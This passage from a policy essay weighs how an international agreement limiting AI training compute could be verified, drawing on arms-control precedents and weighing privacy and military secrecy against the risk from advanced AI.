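If the limit did fall to the level of a home computer, governments could start with a register of graphics card sales. It would record who bought each card but not what they did with it. Shops sell tens of millions of cards a year, and people resell them, so the register would have to cover private sales too. It would miss cards sold before it began. Anyone who stole the register would have a list of expensive equipment with the owners' addresses.

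A licence would give the government more control. Cards could stop working unless their owners renewed permission, as Representative Foster proposes for advanced processors. A licence for home users would go well beyond the Chip Security Act, which would probably exempt gaming cards. Owners would also depend on a government service to play games, edit video or do scientific work, none of which involves training a dangerous model.

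To learn what a card was doing, the government would need software on the device. The software wouldn't have to read anyone's files, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses only the chip's own counters. But at the classifier's false alarm rate of about 3 per cent, one round of checks on 20 million home computers could produce 600,000 false alarms. Even at one false alarm per million computers a day, the same 20 million would produce about 7,300 a year.

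Detecting training wouldn't be enough either, because small amounts would still be legal. A home machine a third as fast as an H100, running at half its peak 16-bit speed, would take about 702 days to reach a monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP. If the threshold fell threefold a year to stay equally strict, after three years the machine would reach it in 26 days. The software would have to add up each owner's training over weeks, and its records could show when they were at home and when they slept. Because these records would come from inside a home, they would also raise harder legal questions about privacy than a cloud company's billing records.

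The program would have to be compulsory, but home users normally choose their own operating systems and can remove programs they dislike. Enforcing it would mean using secure boot to stop every private computer from starting without approved software. A flaw in that software could expose all of them at once.

Barnett suggests avoiding much of this by limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent instead. The chips would stay in a few large data centres that are easy to track. This seems much better than putting monitoring software in people's homes, but it would give cloud companies records of work that buyers could otherwise have kept private.

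### Apple's plan to scan photos

Apple came close to putting compulsory checks on personal devices, though for a different purpose. In August 2021, it announced that before uploading photos to iCloud, its storage service, iPhones in the United States would compare them with digital fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse. Apple could examine the matches only after an account had about 30, and an employee would check them before making a report. The company estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

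More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to drop the plan. They feared that once the system existed, governments would make Apple use it to search for other material, such as political images. Apple promised to refuse. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted a version of the matching program from existing iPhone software and found two different pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple said that this was not the final version and that the system had other safeguards, but the company postponed the plan that September and abandoned it in December 2022. It later said that scanning everyone's private files would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to demands for wider surveillance.

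Monitoring home computers for AI training would be less intrusive in one respect, because power and memory readings reveal less than photos. In most other respects it would be harder to justify:

| | Apple's plan | Monitoring training at home |
|---|---|---|
| What the software looks for | Copies of known illegal images | A type of activity that is usually legal |
| Who can avoid it | Anyone who doesn't upload photos to iCloud | Nobody with a covered computer |
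| When a person is flagged | After about 30 matches | After an estimated amount of computation |
| Who decides what to look for | Apple, using lists from child-safety organisations | Governments, possibly including foreign ones |

Apple could compare photos with a list of known images, but no such list exists for dangerous training runs. A hobbyist's image generator and an early step towards a dangerous model may produce similar readings. Somebody would probably have to look at the code to tell them apart, which would remove the privacy advantage. Apple gave up its plan even though the plan was narrower, had a widely supported aim and covered devices that Apple controlled. That doesn't prove the public would reject every such scheme, since people might accept more to prevent a catastrophe.

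### Restricting research instead

Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and say that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable" whether or not it would work. This is firmer than the position Scher took a year earlier with Thiergart, when they listed monitoring consumer hardware as a possible harm to privacy but expected the danger from AI to outweigh such harms in most cases.

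To keep home computers below the limit, the draft would restrict research that makes training cheaper. The restrictions would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would divide this work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it didn't advance general abilities. The restrictions could also cover ways of collecting and generating training data, which matters if Epoch AI is right about the importance of data.

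Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, follow changes in their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Far more people own home computers. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

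Restricting research on cheaper training methods would intrude less on privacy than monitoring home computers, but it would limit freedom of inquiry more. A student who found a cheaper way to train a language model on her own computer might have to report the method and keep it secret, even though no one would be monitoring what she did on it. The restrictions would also delay improvements that let people train capable models privately instead of sending their data to a cloud company. Researchers would still lose some privacy.

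Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They point to precedents, including a 1946 US law that makes some information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. It remains unsettled whether that rule is compatible with free speech. In 1979, the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. More encouragingly, biologists agreed in 1975 to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. AI researchers might find a similar agreement harder to keep, because it would prohibit much of their field's work.

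The restrictions would also have to work extremely well. If they slowed the yearly fall in the compute needed from threefold to 1.5-fold, the limit would reach a home computer in 9.5 to 12.5 years. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades. The yearly fall would have to be no more than about 10 per cent for the limit to take at least 40 years to reach a home computer. A single discovery could also undo years of restraint. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. They also concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work unnoticed on an entirely different approach to AI.

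Still, the restrictions seem preferable to software on every home computer, because they would affect far fewer people and could gain several years even if they worked imperfectly. Barnett warns that they would fail if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate, or if governments ran secret research programmes. The restrictions would also become much less effective once AI systems could do the research. Governments would then have to monitor the computers running those systems, including small clusters that the draft does not currently cover.

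## Military and intelligence data centres

The MIRI draft exempts home computers because they are small. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies would ask for an exemption too because their work is secret, but some of their data centres are very large. Suppose a defence ministry owns 10,000 H100s and uses them to translate intercepted calls, search satellite images and simulate weapons. In about 56 hours at half speed, the chips could perform 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft would ban training. A rival government could hardly ignore such a site, but the ministry would have good reasons to keep the rival's inspectors out.

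### The transparency–security trade-off

Monitoring an arms agreement has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same access may help the other side attack it. Negotiators have struggled with this problem since long before computers, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that it is the main obstacle to agreements on limiting weapons. If no level of access satisfies both sides, they can't reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with one.

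In their model, one state may secretly arm and another monitors it. In each period, an attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, monitors detect it with probability τ. The model assumes that nobody can hide a success, so a cheat loses the benefits of the agreement with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). Leaving out the model's discount for later gains, a state has no reason to cheat if

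(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

S is the value the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is how much better off the state would be if it armed successfully than if the other side caught and punished it.

For illustration, let λ be 0.1, S be 10 and k be 1. Monitors must then detect at least 44 per cent of attempts if G is 60, and at least 78 per cent if G is 90. A technology that promises a larger military advantage therefore needs closer monitoring.

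Access also has an upper limit. As inspectors learn more, the monitoring state's prospects in a war improve, and at some point it would gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. If the monitoring state reached that point at a detection rate of 60 per cent, an agreement would be possible in the first example but not in the second.

Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that monitors never accuse an innocent state. They say a modest rate of false alarms wouldn't change their results much, but a high rate would make agreements harder to sustain. Some methods for checking chips might well produce a high rate.

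The danger of inspections depends largely on what else is at the site. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Coe and Vaynman explain that visits to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets for an attack.

Monitoring could also expose a military weakness. In the early 1930s, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Similarly, if a ministry had let its rivals believe that all 10,000 of its AI chips worked when 4,000 were broken, an accurate count would be a military setback even if it found no violation.

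### Two tests for a computing cluster

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two properties of a technology to predict how hard it will be to control. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when distinguishability is low, and that access exposes more secrets when integration is high.

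Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 military technologies for distinguishability (how easily military use can be told from civilian use) and integration (how widely the technology is used). Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but it has few uses. States accepted intrusive inspections of it partly because a visit to a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft. The worst combination for arms control is low distinguishability with high integration, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". It includes drones, cyber weapons and, from about 1970, satellites. The only agreement they found on a technology in this zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

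The talks on anti-satellite weapons are an example of the dead zone. The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds between 1978 and 1989, and all failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed for verification could create an unacceptable risk.

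A computing cluster does badly on the first test. For this test, Vaynman and Volpe look at a technology's physical properties, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it between military and civilian use. Military and civilian clusters can use the same chips and much of the same software. A fence and armed guards may identify the owner, but the owner can convert the cluster in the time it takes to load another program.

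A military data centre might use the same chips to plan supply routes in the morning and analyse intercepted messages at night. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists what a monitor could learn while checking the size of a training run, including how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the "dead zone" and expect attempts to control its military uses to fail. But their data set leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it contains no close equivalent of a computing cluster. They also assume that inspectors would have to study an AI system's inner workings to find out whether it was military.

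Inspectors wouldn't need to know what each job was for to enforce a limit on the size of training runs. The limit would apply equally to military and civilian work, so they would only have to distinguish large training runs from other work. Experiments with power meters suggest that they often could. Daley is also somewhat more hopeful about clusters, because they are visible physical installations. But if an agreement exempted military work, inspectors would have to find out each job's purpose, which is much harder than finding out its size.

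### Gate monitoring and missile telemetry

The most encouraging precedent is the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. They later decided they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors with the same access might have learned about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

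The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to monitor the gate of one factory in each country. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). Inspectors could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases x-ray it, but they could not enter the factory or look inside the trucks.

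Votkinsk also made missiles that the treaty allowed. American engineers designed a sensor that would show whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but accepted this because the inspections would detect enough cheating at a much lower risk to American secrets.

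The nearest equivalent for a data centre is a gateway that takes fingerprints of the traffic on its cables. But a model is easier to smuggle out than a missile. The SS-20, the best-known of the banned missiles, was more than 16 metres long, while a 200-gigabyte model fits on a memory card smaller than a fingernail. The ministry could also train a forbidden model and use it in the same building, whereas a missile has to leave the factory before anyone can use it.

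According to Scher and colleagues, the START I treaty of 1991 required each side to give the other almost all the sensor data its missiles radioed to the ground during test flights (telemetry), together with any equipment and information needed to read it. Experts could use this data to work out how much weight a missile could carry and how many warheads it released, but they didn't see the factory or the design of the warheads.

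Scher and colleagues suggest that some governments could share data about their chips, much as rival states shared recordings of their missile broadcasts. This would build on what cloud companies already collect, and the obvious source would be the chips' own counters. But counter readings would be harder to verify. Each side could pick up the other's missile broadcasts with its own antennas, so handing over a false recording was risky. Nobody outside a data centre receives a second copy of its counter readings, so a rival couldn't tell whether a government had replayed old ones unless the rival also had a trusted meter at the site.

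### Managed access and the right to log off

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further than either of these treaties by allowing surprise visits to secret sites. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The host must let the inspectors in but can use "managed access" to shield secrets, as long as it provides evidence of compliance.

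Under the convention's annex on verification, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computer systems, and turn off devices that display data. It may also limit sample analysis to testing for banned chemicals or their traces, and ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting all of them.

These rules make sense for chemicals. A nerve agent can leave traces on pipes and in drains long after production stops, so inspectors can find the evidence without using the plant's computers. Those computers only run the plant or store its secrets, and most of what they contain is irrelevant to the convention.

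In a data centre, the computers' activity is the evidence, so the same right to stop work or log off computers would defeat the inspection. If the ministry stopped all work before the inspectors arrived, the inspectors would find 10,000 idle chips, whose working memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Staff could move the saved weights to another site or encrypt them. If the ministry only logged off the screens, the chips might keep training, but the inspectors could not see what they were doing.

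Under the convention's timetable, the host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. In 108 hours, the ministry's chips could perform about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP at half speed. After the inspectors landed, the ministry could therefore start and finish a training run larger than the MIRI draft would allow, then erase the records before letting them in.

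Managed access could still work for computers under different rules. The host could cover its screens, remove papers and choose the inspectors' route, but it would have to leave the chips and meters running. A sealed recorder, installed long before any inspection, would have to show what happened between the request and the visit. Without it, even an inspector who arrived within an hour would learn only what the chips were doing at that moment. The host might also let a trusted cluster re-run a few randomly chosen jobs.

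The random choice of buildings would also need tighter limits. If the ministry could exclude a tenth of its racks from the draw, it could use the 1,000 chips in them to perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks, and visits to the other racks would not reveal it.

The convention partly addresses this difficulty. A host that shields an item must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the item isn't part of a violation, for example by lifting part of a cover. A brief look inside may be enough for a locked container, but it shows nothing about the work a rack of chips is doing, so the host would have to provide records or measurements instead.

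There is little evidence of how managed access works in a serious dispute, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. The 1998 US law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Governments would probably want at least as much freedom to protect an intelligence agency's computers.

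### Espionage through the Iraq inspections

Defence ministries can cite Iraq when they warn that inspectors may be spies. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure that Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Meanwhile, the United States was secretly helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz, say that the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

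The inspectors needed access to the places that mattered most for Saddam's safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so an inspector who interviewed its staff could learn about both.

Iraq let inspectors into many sites but obstructed visits to military and intelligence sites. Senior American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons. In fact, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show that he and his officials worried that inspections would endanger the regime's security. Coe and Vaynman think that without this fear, Iraq could have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is a strong claim about a war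 with several causes, but the recordings support the part about Saddam's motives.

If a state refused to admit inspectors to a military data centre, the refusal would be just as hard to interpret. The state might be training a prohibited model or protecting the names of its agents. A rival would probably assume it was training the model, unless the agreement gave the state a way to show its compliance without revealing secrets.

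Sending inspectors from an international body instead of a rival state would help only if the body could keep spies out. The Iraq inspectors worked for the United Nations, but this did not prevent the espionage. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. States inspected each other in 95 per cent of the bilateral cases, and treaties with many members used international inspectors about ten times as often as bilateral ones.

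The same doubt applies to written declarations. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes that data centres list all their hardware in confidential reports, as states do for nuclear material. The lists could cover chips, memory, network equipment and cooling systems. The risk of a leak may be acceptable for a commercial site, but an attacker could use an intelligence agency's list to work out which cooling unit to destroy. The list's confidentiality would depend on the security of the organisation that promised it.

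### Exempting military work

The simplest way to protect these secrets is to leave military work out of the agreement. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If somebody later uses the same system for civilian purposes, the Act applies.

This exemption makes more sense in the AI Act than it would in a treaty. The EU was mainly regulating products within its own market, and its members wanted to keep control of their national security. It didn't have to convince a rival that European armies were complying. The purpose of a treaty between the United States and China would be to assure each country that the other was complying, and each would worry about the other's armed forces at least as much as about its companies.

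The word "exclusively" would also be hard to enforce. To check whether a training run qualified, an inspector would have to learn what the model was for, which is the secret the exemption is supposed to protect. If the inspector had to accept the ministry's word, any government could move a forbidden project to a military site and call it defence work.

The history of nuclear testing suggests that governments would use such an opening. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check for secret underground tests, but the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that inspections could provide reassurance but also created opportunities for espionage. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, which both continued for decades. It was still worthwhile because it kept radioactive fallout out of the air. An AI treaty would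 gain much less by moving dangerous training runs to military sites, because the models would be just as dangerous there.

A small exemption would do less harm. About 64 H100s at half speed would need a year to perform 10^24 FLOP, so a state with that many secret chips could not quickly break the MIRI draft's ban. The limit would have to apply to a state's exempt chips in total, because several small sites might share one training run. But 64 chips would be of little use to a modern intelligence agency, and the limit would have to fall as training became more efficient.

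### Keeping military and civilian sites apart

In 2024, verification researchers advised governments to build AI data centres away from military installations. An inspector could then visit a commercial cluster without passing a radar station or a weapons store. The advice follows from Coe and Vaynman's argument, since inspections are less dangerous where there are fewer other secrets nearby.

Rockets provide some evidence that separating military facilities from others helps. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Vaynman and Volpe explain that Soviet missiles and space rockets then used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets flew from well-known centres. The Americans stopped asking for inspections,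 and the two sides agreed on limits. START I later banned both countries from keeping long-range missiles at space-launch facilities.

Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change mainly to the separation of the rockets, while Vaynman and Coe attribute it to better spy satellites. Both may have contributed. Either way, separating computers would achieve less than separating rockets did, because the rockets also came to look different and the chips would not. Separation would make it safer to inspect the civilian sites, but it wouldn't reveal what the military ones were doing.

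A related rule in the MIRI draft would have governments try to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers, because mixing them might make it harder to verify what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues concede that many data centres mix the two today and that separating them might not be worth the trouble.

The United States is opening military bases and other federal sites to AI data centres. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Defense Department to identify suitable land on military bases and lease it for data centres. In October, the Air Force invited companies to propose AI data centres on about 3,100 acres at five bases. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites for similar projects, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, where it also does nuclear weapons work.

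Even if a company that leases land on a military base has only commercial customers, foreign inspectors would have to travel through or beside the base to reach its chips. A separate entrance and a fence could reduce this problem, and would be cheaper to include in the original plans than to add later.

In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide its models on the department's classified networks. These companies therefore now have military secrets to protect as well as trade secrets.

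But classified work often runs on separate machines. In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on computing for the US government. It planned to start construction in 2026 and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity in cloud regions reserved for government work, including secret and top-secret regions. This separation follows the spirit of the advice, because an inspector could check Amazon's commercial chips without seeing the classified ones. But an exemption might cover a lot of computing. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, 1.3 gigawatts could power more than a million chips, although Amazon won't use all of it for AI.

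China's government has long promoted "military–civil fusion", in which companies and the armed forces share technology and facilities. An American inspector might therefore find it hard to identify a purely civilian site in China, and a Chinese official could now say the same about some American sites.

### Lighter checks for sensitive sites

The MIRI draft covers military data centres, but its technical body would choose the checks for each site based on how likely the site was to be used for AI and how sensitive it was for national security. At the more sensitive sites, inspectors would rely more on automated equipment, have less physical access and follow stricter security rules.

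Scher and colleagues accept that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring. They also note that a military data centre may have more computing capacity than 16 H100s without being used for AI. The verifier would still have to establish that the site wasn't being used for dangerous AI.

The plan depends on tamper-resistant equipment that isn't ready, so the draft relies on inspectors who stay on site until it is. Military sites would be the first to lose those inspectors. Lighter checks might be weakest at these sites because their owners have some of the best hackers and laboratories in the country, which would make a government most able to cheat there.

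If no method gave the technical body enough assurance, the draft would require the operator to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This closes the loophole on paper, but few governments would turn off an intelligence agency's computers because a rival found the monitoring inadequate.

The draft could also alarm defence ministries. It gathers AI chips at declared sites partly so that other countries can disable them more easily if a government breaks the agreement. That threat may be a useful deterrent for a commercial cluster, but a defence ministry would see a list of targets that it had helped draw up, and Coe and Vaynman would expect it to resist.

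Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different rules for different sites might damage the agreement if governments saw them as unfair. The United States and China would have a strong influence, through their vetoes, over which of their own sites counted as sensitive. A country without a veto might have to admit foreign inspectors to a university laboratory while the two largest AI powers kept them out of much bigger military clusters. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar inequality, since the five nuclear powers it recognises don't have to accept the full inspections that other members do. That treaty has lasted more than half a century, but the inequality has caused resentment throughout.

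The inequality would be easier to accept if lighter checks exposed fewer secrets while still providing the same proof of compliance. Daley calls the property that would allow this "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can separate the evidence of compliance from its other secrets and verify what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. The sensor at Votkinsk came close to this for missiles. Daley cites recent research that reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that its methods would work against a government determined to extract more.

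Even a simple power meter can reveal military secrets. Our ministry's chips might become much busier in the days before an attack, as analysts process images of the targets, and a rival who saw the readings live would know to prepare. Delaying the readings by a month would protect the operation, but the site needs only 56 hours for a run of 10^24 FLOP, so a violation would be detected far too late. A sealed device that examined the readings on site and sent out only an alarm would be better, though both sides would have to trust it.

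### Inspections triggered by anomalies

Someone would still have to decide when an alarm justified an inspection. Under most treaties with challenge inspections, one government must first accuse another, which may harm the accuser politically. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for Uppsala University, say that challenge inspections tend not to happen when a great power protects the suspected violator. They propose that unusual computing patterns should trigger an inspection automatically.

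The first layer would be continuous monitoring, based on electricity data, semiconductor exports, patterns in cloud use and data that companies share voluntarily. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when an anomaly appeared or a government requested an inspection.

The proposal would protect most secrets most of the time, because inspectors would come only when there was a reason. It would also make it harder for powerful countries to shield themselves or their friends from inspection. However, the first layer would provide little information about military sites. A base may generate its own electricity, an intelligence agency doesn't sell cloud services, and neither is likely to volunteer its data. A separate sensor would therefore have to trigger inspections of these sites.

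That sensor would need a very low false-alarm rate. The building meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated gave a false alarm in 1 per cent of five-minute readings. If each reading could trigger an alarm on its own, one site would have nearly three false alarms a day. Requiring a suspicious pattern to last for a day or more would help, but it would use up a large part of the 56 hours in which the ministry could finish a forbidden run.

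Military activity also produces anomalies. A crisis might double the load on an intelligence agency's chips overnight, and an automatic rule could then send in foreign inspectors when the agency least wanted them. The ministry could ask for the right to postpone visits during an emergency, but it could then declare an emergency to finish a training run before inspectors arrived. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of triggers and the terms of access, the hardest parts for military sites, to later work.

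### Comparing the four options

The options differ in how much cheating they would miss and how much they would reveal:

| Option | Loophole | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Any forbidden work at an exempt site | Very few beyond what satellites and spies already find |
| Separation | Military sites remain unchecked unless another rule covers them | Mainly companies' trade secrets |
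| Lighter checks | Work that the sensors miss or the owner disguises | Capacity, busy periods and perhaps signs of a coming operation |
| Full checks | Hidden sites and forged records | The site's layout, staff and equipment, and possibly the work itself |

Completely exempting military and intelligence data centres would be the easiest option to negotiate, but it would leave unmonitored the computers that rivals have most reason to fear. One large exempt site could make careful monitoring of every commercial data centre nearly pointless, because a government that wanted to cheat would use the exempt site.

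Full checks might catch most violations at known sites, but after the inspections in Iraq, few intelligence agencies would believe that foreign inspectors had come only to look for violations. A government that agreed to full checks might also be tempted to leave its most secret computers off the register, and inspectors would then know less about those computers than under lighter checks.

Separation works best alongside the other options. It would let inspectors check commercial sites thoroughly while exposing few military secrets, and it would reduce the number of sites that need special treatment. The remaining military clusters could have lighter checks, with a sealed recorder at each site and a version of managed access that doesn't allow the host to log off its computers. A small exemption, limited by total capacity, could cover the few machines that a state would never let inspectors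 near.

This combination seems more realistic than any single option, but it depends on a recorder that both sides trust and that a skilled owner can't fool. Nobody has built one, so for now two governments that signed an agreement would have to put inspectors beside their most secret computers, switch those computers off, or accept that neither could be sure what the other's computers were doing.

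## How to weigh the costs against the risk

A government that lets inspectors near its computers gives up some secrecy in return for an uncertain gain in safety. Scher and Thiergart say that the choice of which chips to monitor should depend on both the costs of monitoring and the danger from AI, but they call the danger "likely an overwhelming consideration in most cases". If they are right, leaked secrets and lost privacy will rarely be good reasons to monitor less.

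They don't spell out the argument, but it probably runs as follows. Advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, and monitoring would lower that chance. Monitoring can do serious harm, for example by leaking a company's model or users' conversations, but that harm is limited, while the catastrophe might kill everyone. Governments should therefore accept the harm.

An example with invented numbers shows how powerful this argument is. Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and monitoring would cut the chance to 6 per cent. Monitoring would then save 320 million lives on average, which far outweighs the harm from any leak of trade secrets.

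But the same arithmetic would justify almost anything. If a camera in every home lowered the chance of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point, it would save 80,000 lives on average. Scher and Thiergart would rather not monitor more than necessary, and they cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI. The arithmetic may well justify monitoring some chips, but it doesn't help much in choosing between a power meter and a full inspection.

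### The extra risk that a stricter method removes

To choose between two methods, a government needs to know how much more risk the stricter one would remove. A simple formula for the risk that a method removes is

reduction in risk = R × s × d

R is the chance of catastrophe without an agreement, and d is the chance that the verifier detects a violation in time. The remaining term, s, is the share of the risk that would disappear if the verifier caught every violation. It is less than 1 because a government might catch a violator and fail to stop it, and because some of the danger may come from work the agreement allows.

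Suppose, again with invented numbers, that R is 10 per cent and s is 0.5. A mild method that detects 60 per cent of violations would lower the risk by 3 percentage points, and a stricter one that detects 95 per cent would lower it by 4.75. The stricter method's additional costs should therefore be weighed against the further 1.75-point reduction, not against the whole 10 per cent risk.

The gain is even smaller if other methods are already in place. Three mild methods that each detect 60 per cent of violations would together detect 93.6 per cent, if they failed independently. Adding the stricter method would raise that to 99.7 per cent but lower the risk by only 0.3 points. In practice, the mild methods might all fail for the same reason, such as a state's skill at deception, in which case the stricter method would be worth more.

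A cheater can also go where the monitoring is weaker. Suppose the verifier has a 70 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre. If the verifier raised detection at declared sites from 60 to 95 per cent, the cheater would use a hidden site, and the overall chance of detection would rise only to 70 per cent. The operators of declared sites would bear all the costs of the stricter method, but the risk would fall by half a percentage point instead of 1.75. The verifier might do better to spend the money on finding hidden sites.

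### When strictness loses the agreement

A method removes no risk at all if governments refuse to sign an agreement that includes it. Suppose that they would accept the mild method with a probability of 0.8 and the stricter one with a probability of 0.4. These numbers are invented too, but the comparison is useful:

| Method | Chance of detecting a violation | Chance that governments accept it | Chance of both |
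|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Strict | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.38 |

The mild method does better, and the stricter one would do better only if its chance of acceptance rose above about 51 per cent. The size of the risk doesn't affect this ranking, because it multiplies both results by the same amount. Someone who believes AI will probably kill everyone therefore has the most to lose by insisting on a method that governments will reject.

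However, a rejected proposal needn't end the talks. Negotiators who asked for the strict method first, and could return to the mild one if refused, would do better than if they had proposed the mild one straight away, as long as the second attempt had more than about a 28 per cent chance of success. American negotiators did something similar before the INF Treaty, when they moved from proposing inspections of almost any missile site to proposing that inspectors watch a factory gate. The tactic would fail if the first demand convinced the other side that the inspectors were spies.

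A monitoring method can also be too weak to be acceptable. A government may refuse to limit its own AI work if it can't tell whether its rival is doing the same. Because of this transparency–security dilemma, governments may be most willing to accept a moderately intrusive method, but nobody has measured what level of intrusiveness that would be for computing clusters.

Scher and colleagues suggest introducing the MIRI draft in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, to make it easier to accept. They expect this to be more realistic because arms control has usually developed that way. Governments could also learn how much a mild method misses before they accept a stricter one. But the early stages would offer less protection, which matters a great deal if dangerous AI is only a few years away.

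### Surveillance and concentrated power

The costs so far have been limited, but the harm could be far greater if a government that could watch and control its country's computers used that power to suppress opposition, perhaps permanently. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse parts of their plan, which would gather AI infrastructure in fewer places, monitor training runs and track researchers.

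They reply that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. Without an agreement, they expect a private company, possibly with government partners, to build superintelligence under minimal public oversight. Between one and ten people might control it. If it obeyed them, they could gain unrivalled economic, military or technological power that others might never be able to take away. An agreement would give countries time to build institutions that could prevent this.

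How convincing this argument is depends on what the reader expects to happen without an agreement. A few people can use superintelligence to rule the world only if it does what they want, and Scher and colleagues don't think developers are on track to achieve that. In most of the futures they fear, nobody controls the AI. That is an even better reason to stop superintelligence from being built, but it doesn't show that monitoring carries less risk of dictatorship. A reader who thinks superintelligence is decades away will have a different doubt, because the agreement would give governments new powers now to prevent a danger that might come much later.

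Scher and colleagues also point to precedents, since the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. But governments have abused such powers, as when the FBI wiretapped Martin Luther King in the 1960s. The agreement MIRI drafted might last for decades, and even a 1 per cent chance of serious abuse each year would mean about a 26 per cent chance of at least one such abuse over 30 years.

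The case for monitoring is strongest when the monitoring stays inside large data centres. If inspectors count the chips at a site in Johor, Malaysia's government learns nothing about its critics. The case is much weaker for lie detection, lists of experts or software on home computers, because a government could use the same tools against journalists or opposition parties.

Some critics distrust even the methods that engineers design to protect privacy. In online discussions in 2026, they compared these methods to online age-verification systems. They argued that the engineers may sincerely want to protect people, but that agencies that want to spy on everyone will take over the system, because monitoring that protects privacy is easy to turn into monitoring that doesn't.

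How easily monitoring compute could expand into reading people's conversations depends on the equipment. A trusted execution environment reports which program is running, so a government could approve a program that counts operations this year and require one that copies conversations next year, without changing the chips or the inspectors. No software change could make a slow meter on a building's power supply read anyone's messages. Critics who warn of this expansion are therefore right about some designs, and their objection is a good reason to prefer equipment that physically can't collect more than the agreement allows.

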